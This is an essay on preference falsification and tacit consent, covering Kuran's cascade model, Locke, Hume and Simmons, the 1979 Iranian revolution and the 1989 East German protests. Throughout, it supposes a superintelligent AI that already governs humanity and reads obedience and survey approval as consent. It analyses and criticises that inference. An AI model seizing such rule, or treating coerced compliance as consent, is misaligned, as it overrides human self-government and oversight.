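# Preference falsification and inferring consent from behavior under a powerful ruler

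## What it means to infer consent from behavior under a ruler

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's real one, to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. The economist Timur Kuran named the practice and used it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone, including the ruler. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that a regime may have wide public support even though its subjects privately hate it, because people are reluctant to be the first to oppose it openly. Observers and rulers who judge such a regime by what people say and do will therefore overestimate its stability.

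A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, might face the same difficulty if it came to govern. Suppose one has governed for some years and runs the courts, hospitals and schools. Nearly everyone obeys it, its surveys find 94% approval, and nobody demonstrates. It concludes from the obedience and the surveys that people consent to its rule. Whether that evidence supports the conclusion has to be inferred from human cases and philosophical work on consent, because Kuran wrote about human governments and nobody seems to have applied his theory to a superintelligence at length.

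### One subject of this ruler

Suppose Joan, a chemistry teacher, lives under the superintelligence. Her *private preference* is what she would choose in a secret ballot, which is also the test Kuran uses. In one, she would vote to hand government back to an elected parliament. Her *public preference* is what she expresses when others can attribute it to her. When the approval survey arrives on her phone, under her name, she ticks "strongly approve".

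The gap between the two is *preference falsification* if expected rewards or penalties explain it. In Joan's case they do, because the ruler allocates university places and her son applies next year. She has no proof that her answer could count against him, but she would give the same answer whether her fear was accurate or mistaken. Preference falsification can also hide support. If Joan privately liked the ruler but her fellow teachers loathed it, she might grumble along with them.

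*Compliance* is doing what the ruler requires, for whatever reason. Joan complies when she pays her taxes and teaches the prescribed syllabus. Philosophers of political obligation assume that such conduct has many causes. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, lists fear of legal sanctions, habit and various non-rational attachments to community or nation. Compliance is in one way even weaker evidence than the survey, because a person who complies need not be expressing any view. Joan could teach the syllabus exactly as prescribed and still tell every parent who asked that the ruler should go.

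*Consent* is a voluntary and informed grant of authority by someone who could have refused without facing unbearable consequences. The other four terms describe what Joan wants, says or does, whereas consent changes what others have a right to do. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines it as giving someone else a special right to act in an area where only the person consenting is normally free to act. The person consenting also takes on an obligation not to interfere. So if Joan consents to let the ruler decide where she teaches, the ruler may post her to another town, and she would wrong it by sabotaging the move. If she hasn't consented, the ruler needs some other justification for posting her, even if she packs without protest.

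### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Very few people have ever been asked directly whether they accept their government, so philosophers who base political authority on consent have had to infer it from things people do anyway. The best-known attempt is Locke's doctrine of tacit consent in the *Second Treatise of Government*, which holds that anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. Owning land counts as consent, and so does a week's lodging or "barely travelling freely on the highway", which means that anyone who drives to work has consented.

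Locke gave this kind of consent limited force. A landowner who sells his land and leaves is free of the obligation, and living quietly under a country's laws and enjoying its protection does not make anyone a member of the society. Locke required an express promise for membership. Hobbes, a generation earlier, counted even the subjects of a conqueror as consenting once the conqueror let them go about their business, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains. A superintelligence that inferred consent from obedience would be relying on something close to Hobbes's view. Few philosophers now accept that view, because agreement under threat of violence gives a person a prudential reason to obey but no moral one.

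In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume rejects the argument that people consent to a government by living under it. He argues that a poor peasant or artisan can't freely choose to leave his country when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. The man's staying aboard is no evidence that he accepts the captain's authority. If a superintelligence governed the whole world, everyone would be in nearly the same position. Locke's dissatisfied landowner could join another commonwealth or start one on empty land, but under a world ruler there would be no other commonwealth to join and no land outside its rule.

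Hume has another argument, less often quoted, that bears more directly on what a ruler can learn from calm. He imagines a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years, with garrisons so well ordered that nobody rebels or even complains, though the people detest him throughout. When the old prince returns with a foreign army, they welcome him with joy. If living under a ruler amounts to tacit consent, they gave the same consent to both men. An observer who sees only that people live quietly under a ruler cannot tell whether they hate him or love him, so the problem is one of evidence as much as of morals. Hume also describes the mechanism that Kuran later modeled: a usurper's own agents may wish for his fall, but he is safe because they do not know each other's intentions.

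People may also be content under a ruler without having consented to the rule. Hume says that implied consent is possible only where a person "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", and most people born under an established government don't think it does. They inquire into the source of their obedience no more than into the cause of gravity. If Joan had grown up under the superintelligence and never thought that its rule depended on her choice, she might be perfectly happy with it without having consented to it.

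Hume still thought that governments could have a claim to obedience without consent, because he based the duty to obey on society's need for order. He called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists, but thought it had hardly ever existed. A superintelligence could similarly defend its rule by pointing to the many people it had cured. This argument from benefit might be a good one, but it would not entitle the superintelligence to claim that those people had agreed to be governed.

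### When silence does count

People can consent tacitly. In Simmons's example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's compulsory meeting will move from Thursday to Tuesday at eight, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members have consented to the change as fully as if they had said "aye", and they are obliged to attend on Tuesday.

Their silence counts as consent only if the setting meets five conditions that Simmons sets out. The members must be aware that the moment calls for their consent. They must have a reasonable period in which to object and know how to do it. It must be clear when that period ends. The means of objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy. The consequences of objecting cannot be extremely detrimental to the objector. If the chairman had asked dissenters to signal by cutting off an arm, or if objecting had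 invariably led to dismissal and prison, the same silence would not have counted as consent. Minor pressures do not invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet because he is nervous of the chairman, or wants a lift to the station afterwards, has still consented.

Joan's situation fails most of these tests. Nobody has ever told her when she could accept or refuse the superintelligence's rule, so there is no moment when her silence could count as consent. The approval survey comes closest to inviting her consent, but it only records her opinion and gives her no way to withhold authority. She also believes that an honest answer might lose her son his university place. What she can freely choose depends more on what she has reason to fear than on what the ruler would actually do. Simmons admits that his condition about the consequences of dissent is open to dispute, since one could say instead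 that a frightened person genuinely consents but is not bound by it. He thinks the wording matters little, because a coerced "yes" creates no obligation either way.

A ruler might try to fix this by offering everyone a formal choice between staying and leaving. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates describes Athens as offering such a choice, in which any adult who disliked the laws could take his property and go, and whoever stayed had agreed to obey. The philosopher Joseph Tussman defended a similar scheme, arguing that an unpleasant alternative is still an alternative. Simmons doubts that it would work even with generous help for emigrants, because most people value home, family and friends above everything else and cannot take them along. For many of them, leaving would be a disaster, "if only a small one", and that may be bad enough that staying would not show consent.

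Some recent philosophers view tacit consent more favorably. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as a lawyer might and takes tacit consent to be a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. A superintelligent ruler would find either view more useful than Simmons's. But a presumption of consent is fair only to the extent that people have a chance to rebut it, and the absence of dissent means little when people are afraid to dissent. Before relying on Davis or Cíbik, the ruler would have to show that Joan isn't silent out of fear, which her silence alone can't establish.

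### Two questions

The superintelligence can go wrong in two ways when it infers Joan's consent from her behavior. It may be mistaken about what she privately prefers, or it may be right about her preference and still not have her consent.

The first question, an empirical one, is how much Joan's tick on the survey reveals about her real view. That depends on how many people in her position would tick the same box against their real view. Evidence from actual dictatorships bears on this, as do experiments that vary who is listening. A ruler with better instruments might be able to find out what people really think more accurately than any human government has.

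Knowing Joan's private preference for certain would not settle the second question, which is whether she ever granted the ruler anything. Suppose her tick was sincere and she does approve. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude, which is only a feeling of approval or dedication, from consent as an act, which a person performs at some point and which can create rights and obligations. Joan has the attitude but has not performed the act. People can also consent to arrangements they dislike, just as they can make a binding promise they don't intend to keep.

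The ruler might reply that Joan would have said yes if anyone had asked. Simmons treats this as a common confusion. Some conduct shows that a person was in a frame of mind to consent, and he allows that it "implies" consent in a loose sense, but it isn't consent. Ronald Dworkin made the same point about imaginary social contracts when he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The ruler may also have shaped Joan's preferences, through schooling for instance, so her sincere approval might be partly a result of the ruler's influence.

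Still, the empirical question of people's attitudes toward the ruler comes first in practice. A ruler that never asked for consent cannot cite an act of consent, so its claim to have consent rests entirely on those attitudes. If they are hostile, the claim fails.

Both questions bear on a proposal in AI safety. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should act on a prediction of what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. The prediction is meant to look past what people currently say, but it has to start from evidence about actual people. Yudkowsky imagines this evidence as a complete readout of a person's brain state or an approximate model of the mind. If the AI built its model of Joan from her survey answers and her punctual tax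 returns, it would be extrapolating from her pretence. With a good enough readout of her brain, it might avoid that error, but it would still have only a prediction of her agreement. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger among humans, and advised against believing a politician who claims to follow a man's volition while the man protests.

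## Iran, 1979: Kuran's model of hidden dissent and sudden revolution

Kuran's fullest example of a ruler who misread his own people is Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, who fled into exile in January 1979 after a year of mass strikes and demonstrations. Kuran recounts that sixteen months earlier, the CIA had studied Iran and concluded that the country was stable amid the turbulence around it and that the Shah's position was very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the CIA thought the police could handle them. In May 1978 the Empress asked who Khomeini was. In June the Shah still believed that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe, and the leaders of Iran's pro-Soviet communist party agreed with him.

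Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, was not much better informed. In public he announced that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to end the unrest. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. The sociologist Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, describes a more confident Khomeini in the autumn of 1978. In October Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the Shah, visited him outside Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of free parliamentary elections. Khomeini astonished Bazargan by replying that the revolution would succeed completely, and soon. Kurzman suspects that this certainty was closer to trust in God than to a forecast, and notes that Khomeini's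 delegates in Tehran kept no minutes until they had won, because they still feared the state.

The evidence that the revolution surprised the CIA is stronger than the evidence that it surprised the Soviet government. The CIA put its judgment in writing, and according to Kurzman it was still predicting stability a hundred days before the monarchy fell. Kuran only infers that the Soviet government expected the Shah to survive, because it backed him until the last few weeks. But a government can keep backing an ally it expects to fall, for much the same reasons that a subject keeps applauding a ruler he dislikes. Not everyone was surprised, either. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, wrote to President Carter that it was time "to think the unthinkable", and Carter wanted to sack him for scaremongering, according to Times Higher Education's *The improbable revolt*.

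### How the model works

Kuran's explanation starts from a single person deciding what to say. He simplifies politics to a line from 0 to 1, on which the government stands at 0 and the opposition at 1. Each ordinary person has a private preference, x, somewhere on the line, and declares a public preference, y. The declaration brings the person two kinds of utility:

V(y|x) = R(y) + N(y|x)

R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that come from being known to hold y. It grows with the number of people on the same side, who offer one another company, support and a sense of importance. N is the utility of integrity, which shrinks as the gap between x and y widens. Anyone who falsifies a preference gives up some N to get more R. Kuran assumes that siding with one of the two parties always gives a person more utility than declaring a position between them.

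The equation has no term for how well or badly the country is governed. Kuran assumes that people take the regime as given, because one person's declaration has almost no effect on who rules. So even someone who badly wants the Shah gone gets no reason from that wish to be the first to say so.

Suppose Joan privately opposes the ruling superintelligence. Supporting it in public is worth 6 to her in reputation and opposing it is worth 1, while honesty is worth 4 and lying 1. Supporting it gives her 7 in total and opposing it gives her 5, so she supports it. Then the opposition grows, and the reputational values change to 4 for supporting and 3 for opposing. Now supporting gives her 5 and opposing gives her 7, so she changes sides, although her private preference is the same as before.

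Joan switches while supporting the ruler is still slightly better for her reputation. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, which leaves out integrity, she would wait until supporting the opposition was better for her reputation. The people who liked the Shah best had the most integrity to lose by switching. Kuran thinks this is why the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once, and why some held out at great risk after he had gone.

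Because reputation depends on how many people take each side, everyone has to guess how many others will openly oppose the government. Kuran assumes that they all make the same guess, Sᵉ. Each value of Sᵉ sets a dividing point on the line. People whose private preferences lie above it openly oppose the government, and everyone else supports it. As expected opposition rises, opposing becomes more rewarding, so the dividing point falls and milder critics join the opposition. Kuran calls this relationship the threshold function. It also gives each person's *threshold*, the share of others who must already oppose the ruler openly before that person will.

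The opposition people expect, Sᵉ, may differ from what occurs. Actual opposition is S = g(x(Sᵉ)), where x(Sᵉ) is the private preference above which people join the opposition and g is the share of people above it, weighted by influence so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. In Kuran's first example, people expect 70% opposition, but at that level only the 20% of the population with private preferences above 0.5 would join. People then lower their expectation, so fewer join, and the revisions continue until expected and actual opposition are both zero. This is an equilibrium, a level of opposition that comes about because people expect it.

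A society can have more than one equilibrium. In Kuran's second example, private opinion has moved toward the opposition, perhaps after an economic downturn, and there are equilibria at 0%, 50% and 80% opposition. The 50% equilibrium is unstable. If people expect slightly less opposition than that, it dwindles to nothing, and if they expect slightly more, it grows to 80%. In his third example, the opposition has also become better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with foreign money, and the unstable equilibrium has dropped to 20%. If people expect more opposition than that, everyone ends up joining it.

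Kuran then measures how close each society is to an upheaval by its *revolutionary potential*. This is the rise in opposition that a revolution would bring minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start one, each as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

| Kuran's example | Open opposition now | Expected opposition at which it tips | Opposition after tipping | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
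| First | 0% | never tips | 0% | 0 |
| Second | 0% | 50% | 80% | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Third | 0% | 20% | 100% | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

A ruler who counts open opponents finds none in any of these societies, although he is safe in one and another could turn against him completely. Anger can also rise without becoming visible. In a variation on Kuran's third example, a fifth of the people privately want everything the opposition wants. Revolutionary potential rises to 0.85, but still nobody speaks out, because nobody gains by speaking first.

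### Ten people and one changed threshold

The mechanism is older than Kuran's theory. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a decision before a given person makes it too, adapting an idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation. His main example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, and the riot ends with one rioter. Although the two crowds differ by only one person, he imagines newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

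Kuran added to this the idea of preference falsification and an account of where political thresholds come from. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) extended the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and cited Granovetter and Schelling for their analyses of bandwagons. An example with ten people shows what the mechanism means for a ruler.

Suppose their thresholds, as percentages of the ten, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the ruler whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. It stays there because the next two people need to see 20%. Then something lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. Perhaps an official humiliates him, or his daughter finishes school and the authorities lose their hold over her. He joins the first person, which raises opposition to 20%, so the third person joins too. That makes 30%, which is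 enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. This kind of chain is called a *cascade*, and here it stops at 90% because the tenth person would join only at 100%.

Before the change, an observer who saw only public behavior would have counted one opponent and nine supporters, and reported 90% support for the ruler. He would have reported the same if nine of the ten had adored the ruler. Suppose that nine of the ten privately wanted the ruler gone. Then eight of those nine were concealing it, a *falsification rate* (the probability that a private opponent expresses support) of about 89%. He would have had no warning from the mean threshold either, since it was 47% before the change and 46% after it.

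If the observer learned everyone's threshold, he could predict the cascade but would still not know what people wanted. Granovetter points out that a threshold combines costs and benefits, so two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics. Someone with a threshold of 60 might hate the ruler but have small children, or might have no children and only mildly prefer a change. A superintelligence that judged its subjects by survey answers and the absence of protest would know even less than this observer.

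### Fitting the model to Iran

Kuran's evidence that Iranians were hiding their opposition comes largely from the elite. When the Shah founded the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join, and later accounts show that many of them privately resented it. Some senior bureaucrats criticized the lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of monarchy only to family and close friends. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution had been restrained in their criticism of the Shah until just before it, and some had worked for organizations linked to his government.

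This is all consistent with preference falsification, but much of the evidence comes from what people said after the Shah had gone. Kuran concedes in a note that people who served a toppled regime have a strong incentive to claim they did so only to avoid reprisals. Their testimony may therefore be falsified too, this time to please Khomeini's government. It is also weak evidence about the construction workers and bazaar traders who never had to join a party or attend a royal banquet.

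Kuran attributes the start of the cascade mostly to a relaxation of repression. President Carter was campaigning for human rights, and the Shah acted first so that he would not seem to be giving in to American pressure. He gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. People liked these measures, but the measures also made opposition less risky and let critics discover how many other critics there were. The Shah then wavered over whether to use force on the crowds, which made him look weak. Kuran quotes Tocqueville's remark about the French monarchy that the most perilous moment for a bad government comes when it tries to mend its ways. A ruler who invited criticism just to learn what people thought would run the same risk.

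Khomeini, meanwhile, tried to change what people expected. He organized strikes and demonstrations to show that the Shah had lost the country, and told his followers to appeal to the soldiers' hearts even if the soldiers fired on them. The Shah had an army of 700,000, and a soldier who changed sides mattered far more than a shopkeeper who did. As the movement grew, people could see that it would punish the government's supporters if it won, and more civil servants went on strike out of fear.

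By then the pressure to falsify had reversed. The people who marched through the cities shouting "Death to the Shah" included some who had done well under him and stood to lose a great deal from clerical rule. Kuran uses this to explain why the new regime executed or imprisoned thousands of Iranians, including some who had risked their lives in the demonstrations. Its leaders had seen how quickly public support could disappear, and they could not tell which of their supporters would join the next uprising. On this account, the crowds were no better a guide to private opinion than the rush to join Rastakhiz had been.

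### Why the revolution looked inevitable afterwards

After a ruler falls, people can publish complaints they had made only at home, and those who never complained have reason to claim they did. Kuran observes that many people exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old order and how much they risked in opposing it. (Similarly, after elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did.) Historians can then find ample evidence for almost any explanation they favor.

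Kuran thinks that two mental shortcuts, first described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, further distort how people explain revolutions afterwards. The availability heuristic leads people to rely on the information that comes to mind most easily, and after a revolution, that is the information that fits what happened. Marxist historians of 1917 notice the many strikes of the preceding decades, but tend to overlook that strikes were far rarer in the last decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. The representativeness heuristic leads people to expect causes to resemble their effects, so an enormous upheaval seems to need an enormous cause. Some writers blamed the Iranian revolution on the disappointments that followed a fall in oil revenues after 1975. Kuran replies that at any given time in the 1960s and 1970s some group in Iran felt deprived, and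 that Turkey, Brazil and India all suffered badly from the economic shocks of the 1970s without having revolutions.

In experiments that Kuran cites, subjects who had learned how an event turned out overestimated what they and others could have foreseen. Training reduced this hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Even Tocqueville, whom Kuran admires for relying almost entirely on documents written before 1789, called the French Revolution the inevitable outcome of a long gestation.

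The same bias could affect Kuran's own theory. A historian who knows that the Shah fell can exaggerate the amount of hidden opposition as easily as the importance of oil revenues. Kuran more or less accepts this, since he says people looking back on a revolution will overestimate the society's earlier revolutionary potential.

This leads to the complaint that the theory is circular. If the main evidence that Iranians privately opposed the Shah is that they overthrew him, their private opposition can do little to explain the overthrow. Calm in a country is also consistent with the theory, whether because revolutionary potential was low or because it was high and nothing set it off. Hardly any events would count against the theory unless someone had measured private preferences beforehand.

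Kuran grants "some validity" to the charge that the data are lacking. He answers that nobody collects data until a theory gives them a use, and he points to the Allensbach Institute in Germany, which was developing ways to measure the gap between private and public opinion. By 1991 he could cite survey evidence from Eastern Europe that predated the 1989 revolutions, including a 1983 article on how people in five communist countries would vote if they could. He offers nothing comparable for Iran, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Kurzman remarks that in 1977 only "heroes, fools, and provocateurs" would have told a surveyor that they supported a revolution.

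Publishing accurate measurements of revolutionary potential could change the outcome they were meant to predict. Kuran notes that an announcement of high potential might start the revolution, or might alarm the government into preventing it. A ruler could avoid this by keeping the figures secret, but outsiders could not then check them.

### Did Iranians have a preference to hide?

Kurzman's objection is more basic. He interviewed Iranians who had taken part in the revolution, read what others had written or said at the time, and concluded that the uprising was more than a release of preferences people already had. "Preferences changed," he writes, and he includes Kuran's private preferences among the ideas that fall short. In early September 1978, Bazargan still favored a constitutional monarchy and said he did not believe religious scholars could run a government. By the end of October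 he had sided with Khomeini. A leftist woman left a huge demonstration convinced that Islam was a great religion because it made all things possible. A man in Tehran told a newspaper that his wife, whose biggest problem a year earlier had been the clothes she was having sent from London, was now an Islamist activist.

Kurzman's account also casts doubt on thresholds. He describes the mood of 1978 as confusion, meaning that people sensed the rules had changed and no longer knew what to expect. An Iranian asked in 1977 what he would do if the whole country rose against the Shah would have found the question nearly meaningless. Kurzman, who studies revolutions, admits that he couldn't answer it about his own country. If he is right, analysts assign a threshold such as 30% to a person afterwards, and it may not describe anything that was in the person's head beforehand.

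He also disputes what set off the revolution. Apart from a few remarks by liberals and one speech by Khomeini, he finds little evidence that Iranians saw an opening for protest, and none after the Shah cracked down in November 1977. During 1978 they still feared the state but protested anyway. This counts against Kuran's emphasis on relaxed repression. It is weaker evidence against the cascade itself, because people who still feared the army could have drawn courage from the size of the crowd.

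Kurzman's evidence supports Kuran on that point. Surveys of a Dutch union movement in the 1970s, a West German antinuclear movement in the 1980s and the East German revolution of 1989 all found that people who expected larger protests were more likely to take part. Several Iranians described acting the same way. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan said he spoke up once he was certain that the people were not for the Shah. Another demonstrator recalled that after September 1978 people "expressed their inside on the outside" and lost their fear of superiors and subordinates alike. Both accounts seem to fit Kuran's model, in which people already hold a view privately and wait for others to join them before expressing it.

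The stories of conversion are harder to interpret than Kurzman allows. The husband's account of his wife appeared in a Tehran newspaper on February 8, 1979, a few days before the monarchy fell, when it was becoming safer to have an Islamist in the family. Kuran's theory predicts that some people would claim conversions they had not undergone. Bazargan's case is better evidence for Kurzman, because he had opposed the Shah's government for years and had no past support for it to disavow. But he changed his view only of how far the revolution should go and who should lead it, so he is a poor example of a contented subject who turned against the Shah.

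Both things probably happened, but nobody can now tell in what proportions. Kuran's theory partly allows for this. His model holds private preferences fixed during a cascade, but he also gives revolutionary leaders the task of changing them, and says that Khomeini did so brilliantly. If many preferences changed during 1978, a secret ballot in 1977 might not have shown a majority against the Shah. Someone who took that result as support for him would have been right at the time but badly wrong about the following year. Even if a superintelligence knew exactly what everyone privately wants today, it could not tell from that how they will feel once a crowd has formed.

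### Simulated cascades

Researchers have tested the logic of Kuran's theory with computer simulations. One set of simulations drops his assumption that everybody has the same estimate of national opposition, and varies how much of the population each simulated citizen can see. With some refinements to the model, cascades are rare but sweeping, as Kuran expected. How much people know about everyone else matters a great deal, and the short-sightedness of the early followers matters more than the influence of those who move first. A ruler who controlled what people could see of one another might therefore prevent a cascade without changing anyone's private preferences, and the resulting calm would not be evidence of support.

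Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, question a different assumption, that people act exactly when their thresholds are met and never otherwise. They simulated groups of 100 with thresholds averaging 25. When everyone followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly the whole group and the rest failed, depending on small chance differences in who belonged to the group. When they added slight randomness, so that people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

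So a gap like the one that held the ten-person society at 10% might not hold back a nation of millions for long. Sooner or later a few people would speak out before enough others had, and fill it. Macy and Evtushenko also found that chance behavior could start a cascade in groups with too few instigators, and they suggest that this may help explain the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse. But their simulated protesters face no police. In Iran or a similar country, a person who speaks out early may be imprisoned before anyone can join him, leaving the gap open.

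How well a ruler can silence such people depends partly on what it can take away from them. Rubin (2014), in *Centralized Institutions and Cascades*, models regimes that can impose economic, legal, political, social and religious sanctions at once. In his model, these regimes suppress dissent more easily after small shocks, because few citizens will risk so many penalties together, but they are also more prone to massive cascades. A superintelligence that ran the courts, hospitals and schools would be a regime of this type. If Rubin's model is right, long stretches of quiet under such a ruler would be normal even if many people wanted it gone.

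## East Germany and Romania, 1989: what displays of loyalty told the rulers

Kuran had no measurement of what Iranians privately wanted before they overthrew the Shah. The evidence from East Germany is better. A state institute there surveyed young people for more than twenty years and kept the results secret. In March 1990, ten months after the last election under communist rule, East Germans voted freely. The surveys and the free vote help show how sincere people's public displays of loyalty had been.

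East Germany's rulers also had one of the densest networks of informers in history. In 1989 the Stasi, the ministry that combined secret police and foreign intelligence, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million. Another 170,000 to 190,000 people reported to it as unofficial informers, some of whom held senior positions in the opposition. *The East German Revolution of 1989* (Dale 1999) lists Ibrahim Böhme and Wolfgang Schnur as informers, and each led a party that dissidents founded that year. Gareth Dale, who was teaching in Potsdam at the time, learned from his own Stasi file that someone in his left-wing group had been an informer.

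Surveillance on this scale let the Stasi count the government's open opponents. In a June 1989 report, it estimated that there were about 2,500 of them in some 160 groups, or roughly one East German in 6,500. That may have been about right, but it left out everyone who would oppose the government openly only once others did.

On August 31, 1989, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether another June 17 was about to break out. He meant the revolt of June 1953, in which 500,000 people took part before the regime crushed it. According to Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, mass demonstrations were unheard of from then until 1989. One colonel assured Mielke that there would be no such day, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. A colonel who expected a revolt would have had to admit to his minister that he was failing at his job, so his answer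 was no more reliable than a frightened citizen's.

### The ballot and the questionnaire

East Germany held local elections on May 7, 1989. Voters approved the single list of candidates by folding the ballot and dropping it in the box, and anyone who wanted to cross out names had to walk to the booth in front of the officials. The authorities announced that more than 98% had approved the list. Swarthmore College, in its database of nonviolent campaigns, describes the figure as a clear sign of tampering. Observers from opposition groups had attended many of the counts and seen more votes against the list than the officials reported.

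Both voters and officials distorted the official result. Voters who disliked the list approved it anyway, and officials who counted too many votes against it reported fewer. A ruler reassured by the total was relying partly on figures that his own staff had changed for fear of disappointing him. Dale records that Berliners then marked the fraud with a protest on the seventh of each month.

The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had much better figures. It had carried out more than 400 studies since 1966, but could publish nothing on changes in political attitudes until the autumn of 1989. Its director, Walter Friedrich, then set out the results in a collection of articles by Meier, Wielgohs and colleagues (1990). The share of apprentices who identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism fell from 46% in 1975 to 14% by 1985, 9% by May 1989 and 6% by October 1989, when 62% identified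 with it barely or not at all. Students were more loyal, with 61% identifying strongly in 1975 and 35% in May 1989.

The samples were not representative of all young East Germans, and the 1985 figure covers only male apprentices. The respondents filled in written questionnaires in groups, which Friedrich thinks made the promise of anonymity believable. Some may still have doubted it. Students, whom the state selected partly for their loyalty, had more to lose than apprentices, so caution could partly explain their greater enthusiasm.

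The decline might mean that young people changed their minds, or that they grew bolder about admitting what they had always thought. Two other results suggest that many changed their minds. The state promoted atheism as well as Marxism-Leninism, yet the share of apprentices calling themselves atheists fell only from 67% in 1970 to 65% in 1989. If they had simply become less afraid, they would probably have dropped both official creeds. Growing boldness also does not explain why the share who felt strongly attached to the Soviet Union rose from 9% in 1985 to 19% in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power there promising reform, then fell back to 10% in 1988.

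This matters for Kuran's theory because it suggests that much of the opposition the East German regime faced in 1989 was fairly new. If so, the apprentices of 1975 who professed their faith in socialism were not all pretending. The regime's mistake was then partly that it kept collecting displays of loyalty after many of the people making them had stopped believing.

On November 21, 1988, in *Some Reflections on Mental and Cultural Processes in the GDR*, Friedrich (1988) warned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, that young people were growing alienated from the state, and recommended giving citizens more freedom. When Krenz chaired the electoral commission that announced the 98% approval six months later, he had already seen better evidence than the election could give him.

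### Leipzig on Mondays

The protests that ended the regime grew out of weekly prayers for peace at the Nikolaikirche, a church in Leipzig. Dale gives estimates of how many people demonstrated there and what share of them the police arrested.

| 1989 | Demonstrators | Share arrested |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 80–300 at a time | 10–40% |
| September 4 and 11 | 1,000–1,300 | 10% |
| September 18 | 2,300 | 8% |
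| September 25 | 5,000–6,000 | 0.11% |
| October 2 | 15,000–30,000 | 0.09% |
| October 7 (a Saturday) | 10,000 | unknown |
| October 9 | 70,000–100,000 | 0% |

Each demonstrator's risk of arrest fell by a factor of about 70 between September 18 and 25, and the growth of the crowd accounts for only a small part of that. On Dale's figures, the police arrested some 180 people on the 18th and about six on the 25th, when the crowd was little more than twice as big. The police seem to have been caught off guard. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989*, police lines blocked the way to the market, so the crowd went to a large square, met people waiting in the side streets, and marched along the city's ring road for the first time. The police did nothing to stop the march.

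The government responded with more force. Before the next Monday, officials warned workers to stay out of the city center and threatened to expel students who took part. That Monday the police used truncheons, dogs and water cannon, and lost 65 caps and two truncheons to the crowd. Over the following six days they made as many as 5,000 arrests across the country. Dale describes the celebration of the state's fortieth anniversary on October 7, which one senior official who was there compared to the *Titanic*. A boys' choir sang about peace to the dignitaries while about 5,000 demonstrators chanted outside.

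Many people expected a massacre in Leipzig on October 9. The Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square that June. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* records that Leipzig's hospitals had cleared whole wards, called in staff for the night and stocked extra blood. The authorities had mobilized 8,000 soldiers, police and Stasi men. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur joined a pastor and three local party secretaries in appealing for calm. At least 70,000 people marched despite the danger, and nobody opened fire. Four weeks later, on November 6, more than 300,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened within days.

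Arrests had been rare at the previous two Monday marches, but on October 9 there was talk that demonstrators would be shot, so greater safety alone doesn't explain the crowd. Like the Iranians Kurzman interviewed, some of these demonstrators must have been badly frightened, and the likely size of the crowd may have mattered more to them than what the police would do.

The opposition was also surprised by how many people supported it, though it had every reason to look for hidden sympathizers. In early October, New Forum, the best-known of the new opposition groups, called a meeting in a Potsdam church and expected about a hundred people. Some 4,000 came, and the organizers held three meetings in a row to fit everyone in.

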